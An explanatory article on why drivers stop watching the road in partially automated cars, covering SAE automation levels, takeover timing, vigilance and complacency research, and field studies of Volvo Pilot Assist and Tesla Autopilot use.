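# Driver inattention under partial driving automation, and the danger of short-notice handovers

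## What does a partially automated car do, and what is left to the driver?

Partial driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates a car for long stretches while a human in the driver's seat watches the road. The human is still the driver, and has to notice and correct the car's mistakes, such as drifting toward a barrier or failing to slow for a stopped lorry. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, see a difficulty in this arrangement because drivers tend to watch less closely when the car drives well, and the few moments when they must step in often come with little or no warning.

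### Who has to notice a problem

Engineers, carmakers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). The levels are defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that is usually called J3016. At Level 1, the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it does both at once. At Level 3, conditional automation, it does all of the driving in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but may need a human to take over when those conditions end or something breaks. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop even if no one takes over.

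For driver inattention, the most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3, because it determines who must notice that something is wrong. At Level 2 the driver must, since there are events that the feature cannot recognise or respond to, according to SAE International. At Level 3 the car checks its own performance and issues a takeover request, a signal that the human should resume driving. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, states that the Level 2 driver "must constantly supervise", while the Level 3 user must drive "when the feature requests".

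SAE International uses a telephone to illustrate the difference between monitoring and receptivity. A person who hears a phone ring was not necessarily monitoring it beforehand. Level 3 requires this kind of readiness, which the standard calls receptivity, while Level 2 requires monitoring. A Level 3 user must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, even without a request to take over, but is not expected to notice problems that only a watchful driver would catch.

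The levels describe roles and are a poor guide to how well a system drives. SAE International explains that tests cannot determine a feature's level, because the level reflects what the manufacturer intends the human and the system each to do. A car that gets through city junctions all day without help is therefore still at Level 2 if its maker expects the driver to supervise. SAE International also notes that a driver who fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver.

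Carmakers and journalists have added labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", usually for cars that allow hands-free driving or handle city streets. The standard excludes fractional or qualified levels because they blur the division of roles between driver and car. Drivers of cars with these labels must still watch the road.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Almost every assisted-driving system on the market is Level 2, according to *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow*, a Reuters report published by TimesLIVE in February 2026. That includes the best known, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can drive on city streets as well as motorways. When Tesla opened the system to customers in the Netherlands, *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*, from the Polish news site Interia, reported that the driver must take over in a dangerous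 situation even if the car signals no problem.

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved stretches of highway, but they must keep watching the road. In December, Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reported that Ford fits version 1.4 to its new vehicles and charges $49.99 a month after a free trial. The billion miles are Ford's own count and measure how much people use the system, not how safely it drives. General Motors sells a comparable hands-free system, Super Cruise. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) lists GM, Ford and Rivian among the companies extending hands-free Level 2 driving to more models.

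Chinese carmakers offer what they call navigation assist, in which the car follows the route in its navigation system and makes the necessary lane changes and exits. BYD has sold its version under the name God's Eye since 2025. BYD and Leapmotor include advanced Level 2 features in the price of the car, whereas Western brands often charge a subscription, TimesLIVE reported. Chinese rules forbid hands-free driving even at Level 3, according to S&P Global, so comparing "hands-free" systems across countries can mislead.

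Mercedes-Benz and BMW have meanwhile pulled back from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz sold the only Level 3 system available to American drivers, Drive Pilot. It worked on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. In Germany it ran at up to 95 km/h. BMW's equivalent, Personal Pilot L3, worked only up to 60 km/h and not in construction zones, in rain or below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). It cost €5,110 in Germany, and too few people bought it.

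Both companies have pulled back from Level 3. Mercedes left Drive Pilot off its refreshed S-Class and turned to a supervised system, MB.Drive Assist Pro. In *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, King (2026) found it impressive, partly because drivers can nudge the car through awkward spots without switching the system off. In *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, Padeanu (2026) reported that BMW still had no Level 3 option on its updated 7 Series in November, though development continues.

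New Level 3 cars are on the way, mostly for later years:

- The Chinese government cleared a first Level 3 car in December 2025, and Volkswagen is testing in the city of Hefei with deliveries planned for 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.
- General Motors will start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and has given no date for its other models, as Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.
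- Ford also aims at 2028, with cheaper electric models.

A driver who buys a new car with assisted driving today will almost certainly have to notice the system's errors.

### Four steps from camera to steering wheel

The way the software works helps explain why an error can be hard to notice. Engineers commonly divide the software into perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car is following a van at motorway speed, and a maintenance truck is stopped in the lane ahead of the van.

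*Perception* turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene, such as where the lane lines are and how fast the van 40 metres ahead is moving. The sensors vary by maker. MB.Drive Assist Pro uses 10 cameras, 5 radar units and 12 ultrasonic sensors, according to Jacobs. Many cars show the driver part of this description as a small picture of the surrounding traffic on a screen. A driver could in principle see that the truck is missing from the picture, but only by comparing the screen with the road at a time when they should be watching the road.

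*Prediction* estimates where everything will be over the next few seconds, including whether the van will stay in its lane or swerve around the truck. The driver usually sees nothing of this step.

*Planning* means choosing the car's own path and speed, such as whether to slow down, change lanes or carry on. The planner is the part of the software that does this. Some cars draw the intended path on the screen or announce a lane change, but they seldom show the alternatives the planner rejected or how confident the software is in the choice.

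*Control* converts the plan into steering angle, braking and power. The driver feels this step through the seat and the wheel, but it comes last. A driver can feel a wrong swerve once it begins, but one who is not looking ahead will feel nothing when the car fails to brake, because it continues as before.

Some systems don't keep these four steps separate. According to S&P Global, Tesla moved to end-to-end driving with version 12 of its software. In this design, one trained network can turn sensor data into driving commands without separate stages. This makes little difference to what the driver sees, which in either design is mainly a screen and the motion of the car.

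### Three ways back to manual control

Engineers use "handover" for the car giving up control and "takeover" for the driver resuming it. Both words describe the same event, which can happen in three ways.

Level 2 automation depends on the driver stepping in without being prompted. In an example from SAE International, a driver sees that the cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a curve, and brakes. No alarm sounds, because the system has not detected a fault. The driver notices the problem only by watching both the road and the car's behaviour.

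Level 3 depends on the car requesting a takeover in good time. In SAE International's example, a radar sensor fails, and the car issues a request, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the human gets ready. If the human never responds, some cars stop by themselves, which is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, but Level 3 does not guarantee one in every situation. The engineering is demanding. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters, in a report carried by TimesLIVE, that the car must detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until the human takes over. He put the time at six seconds at least, and "probably much more".

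A Level 2 system may sound an alert when it detects a fault, but it can switch off at the same instant, so the driver must take over immediately. If the system does not detect its own error, it gives no alert, which is called a silent failure.

Late warnings are a concern in cars already on the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been examining nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency found that the system did not detect poor visibility from causes such as sun glare and fog, and did not alert drivers until just before impact. In several of the crashes, it had lost track of the vehicle in front or had never detected it. The crashes show that the third route occurs outside the laboratory, though not how often. NHTSA had not yet decided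 whether the failures amount to a defect.

### The timeline of a takeover

Researchers describe a takeover using two intervals that both start when the car issues a takeover request. *Takeover time* ends at the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. *Time budget* ends when the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. Takeover time depends mostly on the driver and the situation, while the time budget depends mostly on how early the car issues the request.

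The table below applies both of them to a hypothetical case in which a Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second, approaches a blocked lane.

| Time | Distance covered | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The car issues a takeover request |
| 3 s | 83 m | The driver first brakes or steers: takeover time ends |
| 7 s | 194 m | The car reaches the blocked lane: time budget ends |

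This driver has 4 seconds and 111 metres left to act. Hard braking on a dry road stops a car from this speed in roughly 50 metres, so the margin is comfortable. If the takeover request had come 3 seconds later and the driver had taken just as long to respond, only 1 second and 28 metres would have remained, too little to stop.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles on Level 3 driving, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) point out that any time budget must be at least as long as the takeover time. They also found that researchers disagree about when a takeover has happened. Some measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues measure from the request to the first conscious input, which studies usually detect as a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. They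 prefer this measure because the time to get hands on the wheel is largely reflex and changes little between situations. Takeover times from studies with different definitions cannot be compared directly, and they vary widely even under a single definition.

The timeline fits a silent failure in a Level 2 car poorly, because both intervals start at a takeover request and the car issues none. The driver has only the time between the first visible sign of the error and the hazard, and spends some of it noticing the sign. Takeover times measured in Level 3 experiments leave out this noticing time, because an alarm alerts the driver. Most takeover experiments are of this kind, so their results are likely to underestimate how long a Level 2 driver needs to take over when the car gives no warning.

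The problem is therefore that the driver has stopped watching and then has to take over at once. Either condition alone leaves some room for recovery. A driver who has been following the traffic may already have seen the maintenance truck and have a foot near the brake when the car fails to slow. A driver who has been reading can still manage if the request to take over comes early enough, which is the premise of Level 3. When both conditions occur together, the driver is what researchers call out of the loop, no longer following the road or the car's behaviour closely enough to step in well. The driver then has to find the hazard, understand it and react in the seconds that remain.

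## Why do people stop watching a system that usually works?

Inattention can involve a driver's eyes, hands or mind, and any one of these can be off the task without the others. Drivers take their eyes off the road when they look at a phone, and systems such as BlueCruise allow them to take their hands off the wheel. Mental inattention is harder to observe. A driver can face forward with both hands on the wheel while thinking about work, or look straight at a stopped car and assume that the automation will deal with it.

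Researchers describe the driver's state in terms of a control loop. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) defines a driver who steers and watches the traffic as in the loop, one who lets the car steer but keeps watching as on the loop, and one who has stopped watching as out of the loop, even with hands on the wheel. These are points on a continuum, and researchers have not settled how much watching is enough. Level 2 requires the driver to stay at least on the loop for the whole trip, which is hard for several reasons.

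### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well people such as radar operators watch for faint, infrequent signals. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small regular jumps and reported the occasional jump of double length. The longer they watched, the more double jumps they missed. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes.

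Attention is more likely to decline when a task is long and undemanding and the signals are rare. Level 2 driving on a motorway fits that description well. A person steering by hand has to watch the lane to make constant small corrections. Once the car makes those corrections, the driver is left to catch the car's errors, and weeks may pass without one.

The cause of the decline is less certain. One hypothesis is that too little work leaves people under-aroused, and *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* applies this to partial automation. But *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists both dull tasks and the strain of sustaining a high workload among the contributing factors, so boredom may not be the full explanation. People whose vigilance has dropped are also easier to distract and more prone to drowsiness,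 which makes them more likely to turn to something other than driving. A driver who picks up a phone may therefore have stopped paying attention some time before.

The clock test is good evidence that attention falls when people monitor something for a long time. But we can't use it to estimate how far attention falls in a car, because a road is more interesting than a blank dial and traffic gives a driver reasons to look up.

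### The job that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that automation gives people a job they do badly. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

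Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm could replace this monitoring, but someone would still have to notice if the alarm failed. She added that an operator will not monitor automation effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. When operators have to step in, something has probably already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has very little information to work with.

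Bainbridge also doubted that making operators write down instrument readings would keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within a few seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

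She bases her argument on other people's studies, and "impossible" is too strong for the vigilance research, in which performance drops and then levels off. Drivers also differ from plant operators, since most drivers still do plenty of manual driving. Her main point has nonetheless held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

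### Complacency needs something else to do

Overreliance, or automation complacency, means depending on a system more than its abilities justify, usually by monitoring it too little. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested it with 24 adults on a simplified flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer watched four gauges and corrected most of the faults. The researchers told them to concentrate on the manual tasks but also to catch any fault the computer missed. A Level 2 driver using a phone is in a similar position, except that the participants were instructed to do their other tasks.

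Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For others it alternated between the two. People with the alternating computer soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the consistent computer caught far fewer, and the gap widened over the session. In the last 20 minutes, when the computer caught no faults, the people who had used the consistent computer improved but never reached the level of the other group.

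To the researchers' surprise, it made no significant difference whether the consistent computer caught 14 faults or 9, so consistency mattered more than quality. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning it if the device keeps behaving the same way. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, a NASA report (Prinzel, 2002), describes a later experiment with the gauges moved to the centre of the screen. People still missed faults when the computer was consistent, so the awkward position of the gauges had not been the problem.

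Complacency also depends on workload. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people became complacent after about 20 minutes when they also had manual tasks. When they only had to watch the gauges, they detected faults very efficiently, however consistent the computer was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

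This seems to contradict Mackworth, whose observers had nothing to do but watch and still missed signals. The difference may be that the automation in the gauge experiment missed at least two faults every ten minutes, often enough to keep people engaged when monitoring was their only task. Driving can combine boredom with divided attention. A long stretch without errors bores the driver, who looks for something else to do, and that activity then competes with the road for attention.

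### Trust grows and the picture fades

Each mile without trouble gives the driver a reason to trust the car a little more. Prinzel's review describes trust in a machine as an expectation that changes with experience. Trust drops after a malfunction and then recovers if nothing else goes wrong, so a long period without failures can lead to poor monitoring.

*Do you trust me?* found that, after a couple of hours on public roads, most drivers did not intervene when the car steered around a hazard that suddenly came into view. The researchers inferred trust from this inaction rather than from a questionnaire. The car was avoiding the hazard by itself, so leaving it alone was not a mistake. The result shows how soon people let a car handle an emergency, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when the car gets one wrong.

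Obvious faults make drivers trust the system less. One Tesla driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* was on an interstate in perfect weather when the car braked from 80 mph to about 40 mph for no reason. The driver did not use the system for the next month or so. Such errors are dangerous, but they remind drivers that the car can be wrong. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would also trust a car less, and steer more themselves, if it kept its lane less precisely.

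A driver who trusts the car and looks around less loses situation awareness, the running knowledge of what is nearby, what it is doing and what is likely to happen next. The human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by having people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices. After the program failed, people with lower awareness took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

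People stop watching partly because monitoring a task is a different mental activity from doing it. A person who steers predicts what the car will do, acts, and feels whether the prediction was right. A passive observer gets less feedback and has less need to predict. Training slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list this shift from active to passive processing alongside complacency and fading skills as parts of the out-of-the-loop problem. A driver who looks back at the road still needs time to work out who is in the next lane and how fast they are closing.

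### Mistaking the mode

Attentive drivers can also be wrong about which functions are on. Suppose a driver nudges the wheel to avoid a pothole, and the steering assistance switches off while the cruise control keeps running. On a straight road, the car continues at the same speed and in roughly the same direction, so the driver may not notice the change until the next curve.

Human-factors researchers knew mode confusion from aviation long before it reached cars. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to SA Technologies, the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended an angle of 3.3 degrees. The number was nearly the same in both modes, but the feet-per-minute setting meant a far steeper descent. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes mode confusion as a common problem with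 Level 2 cars, along with mistaken beliefs about what the systems can do.

A driver who is confused about which mode the car is in needs a clearer display, and telling them to watch the road more closely may not help. A driver can also know the mode but misjudge what the car will do, and that problem needs a different remedy.

### Eyes on the hazard, hands on the wheel

The best evidence on such misjudgements comes from three test-track experiments by researchers at Volvo Cars. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers with highly reliable but supervised automation, equivalent to Level 2. The crash figures come from 76 of those drivers, whose data Pipkorn and colleagues later analysed in more detail.

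The drivers sat in a Volvo XC90 that followed a robot-controlled lead car on a rural-road test track near Gothenburg for 30 minutes, at up to 70 km/h. They believed the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was driving it with hidden controls. Before the drive, 16 of the drivers read written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. Both groups learned that they had to supervise throughout and that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane. During the drive, those who looked away too long or too often received reminders.

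After half an hour the car came over a crest, and an object in the lane ahead, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car, was visible about 11 seconds away. The lead car then blocked the view until it suddenly changed lanes, leaving the driver about 3 seconds and 60 metres from the object. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Pipkorn and colleagues call this a system limitation, because the training had covered it, and reserve "silent failure" for a system that is not working as intended. The driver faces the same situation in both cases, because the car carries on without an alert.

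Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed, or 28%. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The researchers had told 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which made little difference:

| | Dummy car | Rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers told to keep hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 crashed | 4 of 15 crashed |
| Drivers free to take hands off | 3 of 15 crashed | 9 of 31 crashed |

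Looking away does not explain the crashes either, since all but one of the 76 drivers looked at the road continuously for the last 2 seconds. None of the drivers who crashed braked, only about half steered, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they thought the car would. After the drive, 95% of them said they had expected the automation to intervene. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. The 26 low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for the high-trust group.

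Pipkorn and colleagues propose that drivers who expect the car to brake respond late because they wait for it to act. As a car approaches an object, the object's image expands in the driver's view. A driver in full control steers or brakes when the image grows faster than expected, but a driver who expects the car to brake accepts more expansion before acting. With 3 seconds available, waiting can use up all of that time. An earlier experiment with adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, fits this explanation. When the system failed without warning, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to wait.

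The drivers rated their trust after the event, so a crash may have coloured their answers, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object, so trust cannot be the only factor. About 70% of those who crashed had also paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the hazard at the end, but may have had a poorer sense of the situation by then. The drivers were also on a test track with researchers in the back seat, so they may not have expected real danger.

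The results do not show that keeping hands on the wheel is useless, because the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit and the hazard was straight ahead. In another experiment, where the car drifted out of its lane, drivers intervened more successfully when the system required hands on the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look up. Having hands already on the wheel may help more with a steering error than with a failure to brake.

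### What watching costs on each trip

Watching takes effort on every trip but is useful only on the rare trip when the car needs help. If errors occur at random and the car needs an intervention once every *m* miles on average, the chance of at least one on a 20-mile trip is 1 − e^(−20/*m*), which falls as the car improves.

| The car needs help | Chance on a 20-mile trip | Average gap | Watching is worthwhile if a missed intervention costs more than |
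|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 100 miles | 18% | 5 trips | $5.50 |
| Once per 10,000 miles | 0.2% | 500 trips | $500 |

The last column shows the average loss from a missed intervention at which watching breaks even, for a driver who would pay $1 to avoid watching for one trip. It is that $1 divided by the chance of an intervention. Some missed interventions are harmless, but others end in a serious crash, so the average loss could easily exceed $500. A driver who knew the odds would have good reason to keep watching even in the better car.

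But drivers have to learn the odds from experience. In the worse car, a driver will need to step in about 20 times in the first 100 trips. In the better car, 82% of drivers will get through 100 trips without needing to step in at all. They will have watched the road on every trip and seen no benefit from it. The better car needs an intervention once every 500 trips on average, which is about once a year for a commuter making two trips each working day. It still gives an inattentive driver far fewer chances to crash, so the calculation does not show that it is more dangerous overall.

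In laboratory experiments, people become complacent even when the automation makes errors much more often. In the gauge experiment by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, the computer with a constant error rate missed either two or seven faults every ten minutes. For a driver at 60 mph, that would mean having to intervene every 5 miles or every 1.4 miles. People still missed many of the faults. At the same speed, a driver whose car needs help every 10,000 miles would go about 167 hours between errors.

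### Is it just irresponsible behaviour?

One could object that this inattention needs no psychological explanation, because drivers know they are supposed to pay attention and those who watch a film have chosen to break the rules. If that were the whole explanation, trained and motivated operators should largely be free of the problem.

The Parasuraman and Manzey review found that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. It also covers automation bias, in which people follow a faulty decision aid or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

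Even airline pilots, who have strong reasons to pay attention, can become complacent. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, and had not used the checklist that would have revealed the mistake. The system meant to warn them was not working. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. It also illustrates Bainbridge's worry about who notices when an alarm fails. Even so, Prinzel's report credits cockpit automation with a significant fall in aviation accidents overall.

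Some inattention is a choice, such as picking up a phone, and people differ in how readily they make it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the backup driver, who was supposed to be supervising it, was watching television on her phone. In the Volvo experiments, most drivers avoided the object after the same half hour of automation as those who crashed, so a crash was not inevitable.

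But drivers often stop paying attention without deciding to. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, minds tend to wander unintentionally during monotonous supervision, and a driver who has lost track of the situation may not have time to recover before a sudden failure.

More instruction may not solve this. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea of irony to their own profession, whose usual solutions (training, procedures, design and more automation) can add to the problem they are meant to reduce. The Volvo experiments give no sign that training made drivers worse, but they do show its limits. All 21 drivers who crashed had learned that the car might not react to an object in its lane, and at least 20 of them were looking at the road throughout the last 2 seconds. A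 penalty for looking away would not have changed what they expected the car to do.

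## How much does attention fall on real roads?

Studies of Level 2 cars on public roads have found different effects on attention. One group of drivers spent about twice as large a share of their time on phones, food and similar distractions with the automation on as they did when driving manually. Other researchers have found small differences, or signs that drivers pay slightly more attention when the car is steering. The results depend on what the researchers measured, who was driving and how long the drivers had used the system.

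Most of the evidence comes from naturalistic studies, in which people make their usual trips in a car with cameras and sensors. Researchers don't give instructions during the trips or stage hazards. The rest comes from on-road experiments, in which participants drive a set route, partly with the automation on and partly by hand.

### How researchers measure attention

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) is a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the AgeLab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A camera filmed the driver from above, and trained analysts marked every moment in the footage when the driver did something on a fixed list of distractions, such as holding a phone, pressing buttons on the centre console, eating or grooming. They noted separately whether both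 hands were off the wheel.

The researchers counted a behaviour only if it lasted at least half a second. They discarded footage that was too dark to read and kept one data point for each second of the rest. Software read the icons on the instrument panel to tell whether the automation was on. The result was the percentage of time drivers spent on each activity, with and without automation.

When a driver's clothes blended into a dark interior, the analysts could not always tell whether the driver was steering with a knee or not steering at all, and had to use their judgement. They also coded what drivers were doing with their hands, which is an imperfect guide to where the drivers were looking, because a person holding a phone may be reading it or watching the road. One group of nine drivers spent 9% of their driving time holding a phone but only 0.5% manipulating one.

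In glance studies, analysts or eye-tracking software sort each moment of video by where the driver is looking, such as the road ahead, a mirror, the instrument panel or a phone. Researchers can then compare how often drivers look away and how long each glance lasts. They often count glances of more than 2 seconds separately, because a car at 100 km/h covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds.

Some researchers measure mental effort with the Detection Response Task. Every few seconds a signal such as a small light comes on, and the driver presses a button as quickly as possible. A slower response suggests that driving is using more of the driver's mental capacity.

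None of these methods measures what a driver expects the car to do. A glance study would have classed nearly all the drivers who crashed in the Volvo test-track experiments as attentive in the final seconds before impact.

### One month with Pilot Assist

The best-known field result comes from a month-long trial by IIHS and MIT with 20 volunteers in Massachusetts, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. IIHS originally reported that the Volvo drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement over a month with Pilot Assist, and that they were over 12 times as likely to drive with both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

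IIHS has since replaced both figures after finding errors in the coding of the Volvo footage. It recoded all of that footage and dropped the Range Rover data, which had not gone through the same checks. The corrected figures for the same ten Volvo drivers are higher, at more than 3 times and 17 times. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) give the revised analysis in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*.

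The correction notice appears to mix up two comparisons. According to the notice, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. But in the fuller results that Reagan and colleagues published in 2024, the 17.4 figure compares Pilot Assist with manual driving during the second fortnight, and the increase from the first fortnight of Pilot Assist to the second was 9.55 times.

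These multiples also make the behaviour sound more common than it was. In the second fortnight, the drivers had both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist and 0.6% of the time in manual driving. The figure of 17.4 is a statistical model's estimate of a ratio of odds, where the odds are the time spent doing something divided by the time spent not doing it. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 3 to 88.

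The range is so wide because the drivers used Pilot Assist very little. The analysis covers only about one hour of Pilot Assist driving by all ten people combined in the second fortnight, so the result is based on less than four minutes with hands off the wheel.

In a car that requires hands on the wheel, taking them off mainly shows that drivers have stopped following the instructions. Phone use is a better sign of inattention, and it rose too. In the second fortnight, drivers manipulated a phone 6.3% of the time with Pilot Assist and 1.7% in manual driving. The difference was statistically significant, but it comes from the same single hour.

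### Two more groups of Volvo drivers

The IIHS and MIT researchers then applied the same analysis to two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers and about 139 hours of driving. Each driver used a 2017 Volvo S90 around Boston for four weeks. The analysis covers only driving above 25 mph (40 km/h) on motorways and similar roads. The table shows the percentage of time drivers spent on visual-manual tasks, defined here as using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming, reading and handling objects.

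| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

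Group A consists of the original ten drivers. Drivers in groups A and B did fewer of these tasks with Pilot Assist than in manual driving at first, and more later. That fits the idea that drivers watch a new system closely until they trust it. Group C drivers were busy with something else for about a third of their Pilot Assist time from the start.

Over the whole month, only group C did these tasks more often with Pilot Assist than without it. If we weight each fortnight by the hours driven, groups A and B spent about 11% of their Pilot Assist time on them, compared with about 14% and 12% of their manual driving. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) concludes that all three groups did the tasks more often with Pilot Assist, which is true of the second fortnight but not of the month as a whole.

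Even in the second fortnight, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in group A was small enough to be due to chance. The difference in group B was large and statistically significant, but it was based on about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist driving. Nearly all of group B's difference came from eating, grooming and similar activities, while the group's use of electronics fell.

Group C is the most informative because it accounts for 26 of the 31.5 hours of Pilot Assist driving. Over the month, its drivers spent about 32% of their Pilot Assist time on visual-manual tasks, compared with 17% of their manual driving time. The difference was statistically significant in the first two weeks but not in the second two.

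It is hard to say why group C was distracted so early, because several things had changed since the first group:

- Volvo had updated the software, so the automatic steering stayed on in more places. A later update made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent.
- The researchers had recruited people who drove at least 100 miles (160 km) a week on highways.
- The trainers had emphasised the benefits of the system. With the earlier groups, they had emphasised its limits.

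In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that spending so much time on roads where the system performs well may have encouraged distraction. That seems plausible, but the study cannot separate this explanation from the others.

Adaptive cruise control, the Level 1 system in the same cars, produced smaller and less consistent changes. In the revised analysis of the first ten drivers, Reagan and colleagues found that disengagement with cruise control alone was similar to or lower than disengagement in manual driving. This suggests that drivers change their behaviour more when the car controls the steering as well as the speed. However, groups A and B together used cruise control alone for only about five hours.

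### Where Tesla drivers look

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* draws on 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch off Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, in ordinary highway driving. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time when Autopilot was on than when it was off, and they made fewer driving-related glances away from the road.

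According to *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*, a news article on the research, drivers did not make up for their extra glances away by looking at the road for longer in between. The researchers also cited two earlier studies of other cars with cruise control and lane centring, in which only 8% to 11% of glances were directed downwards or at the centre controls for more than 2 seconds.

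The study may overstate the effect of Autopilot. Drivers who have just switched it off may be about to change lanes or leave the highway, so they may watch the road more closely in those seconds than in ordinary manual driving.

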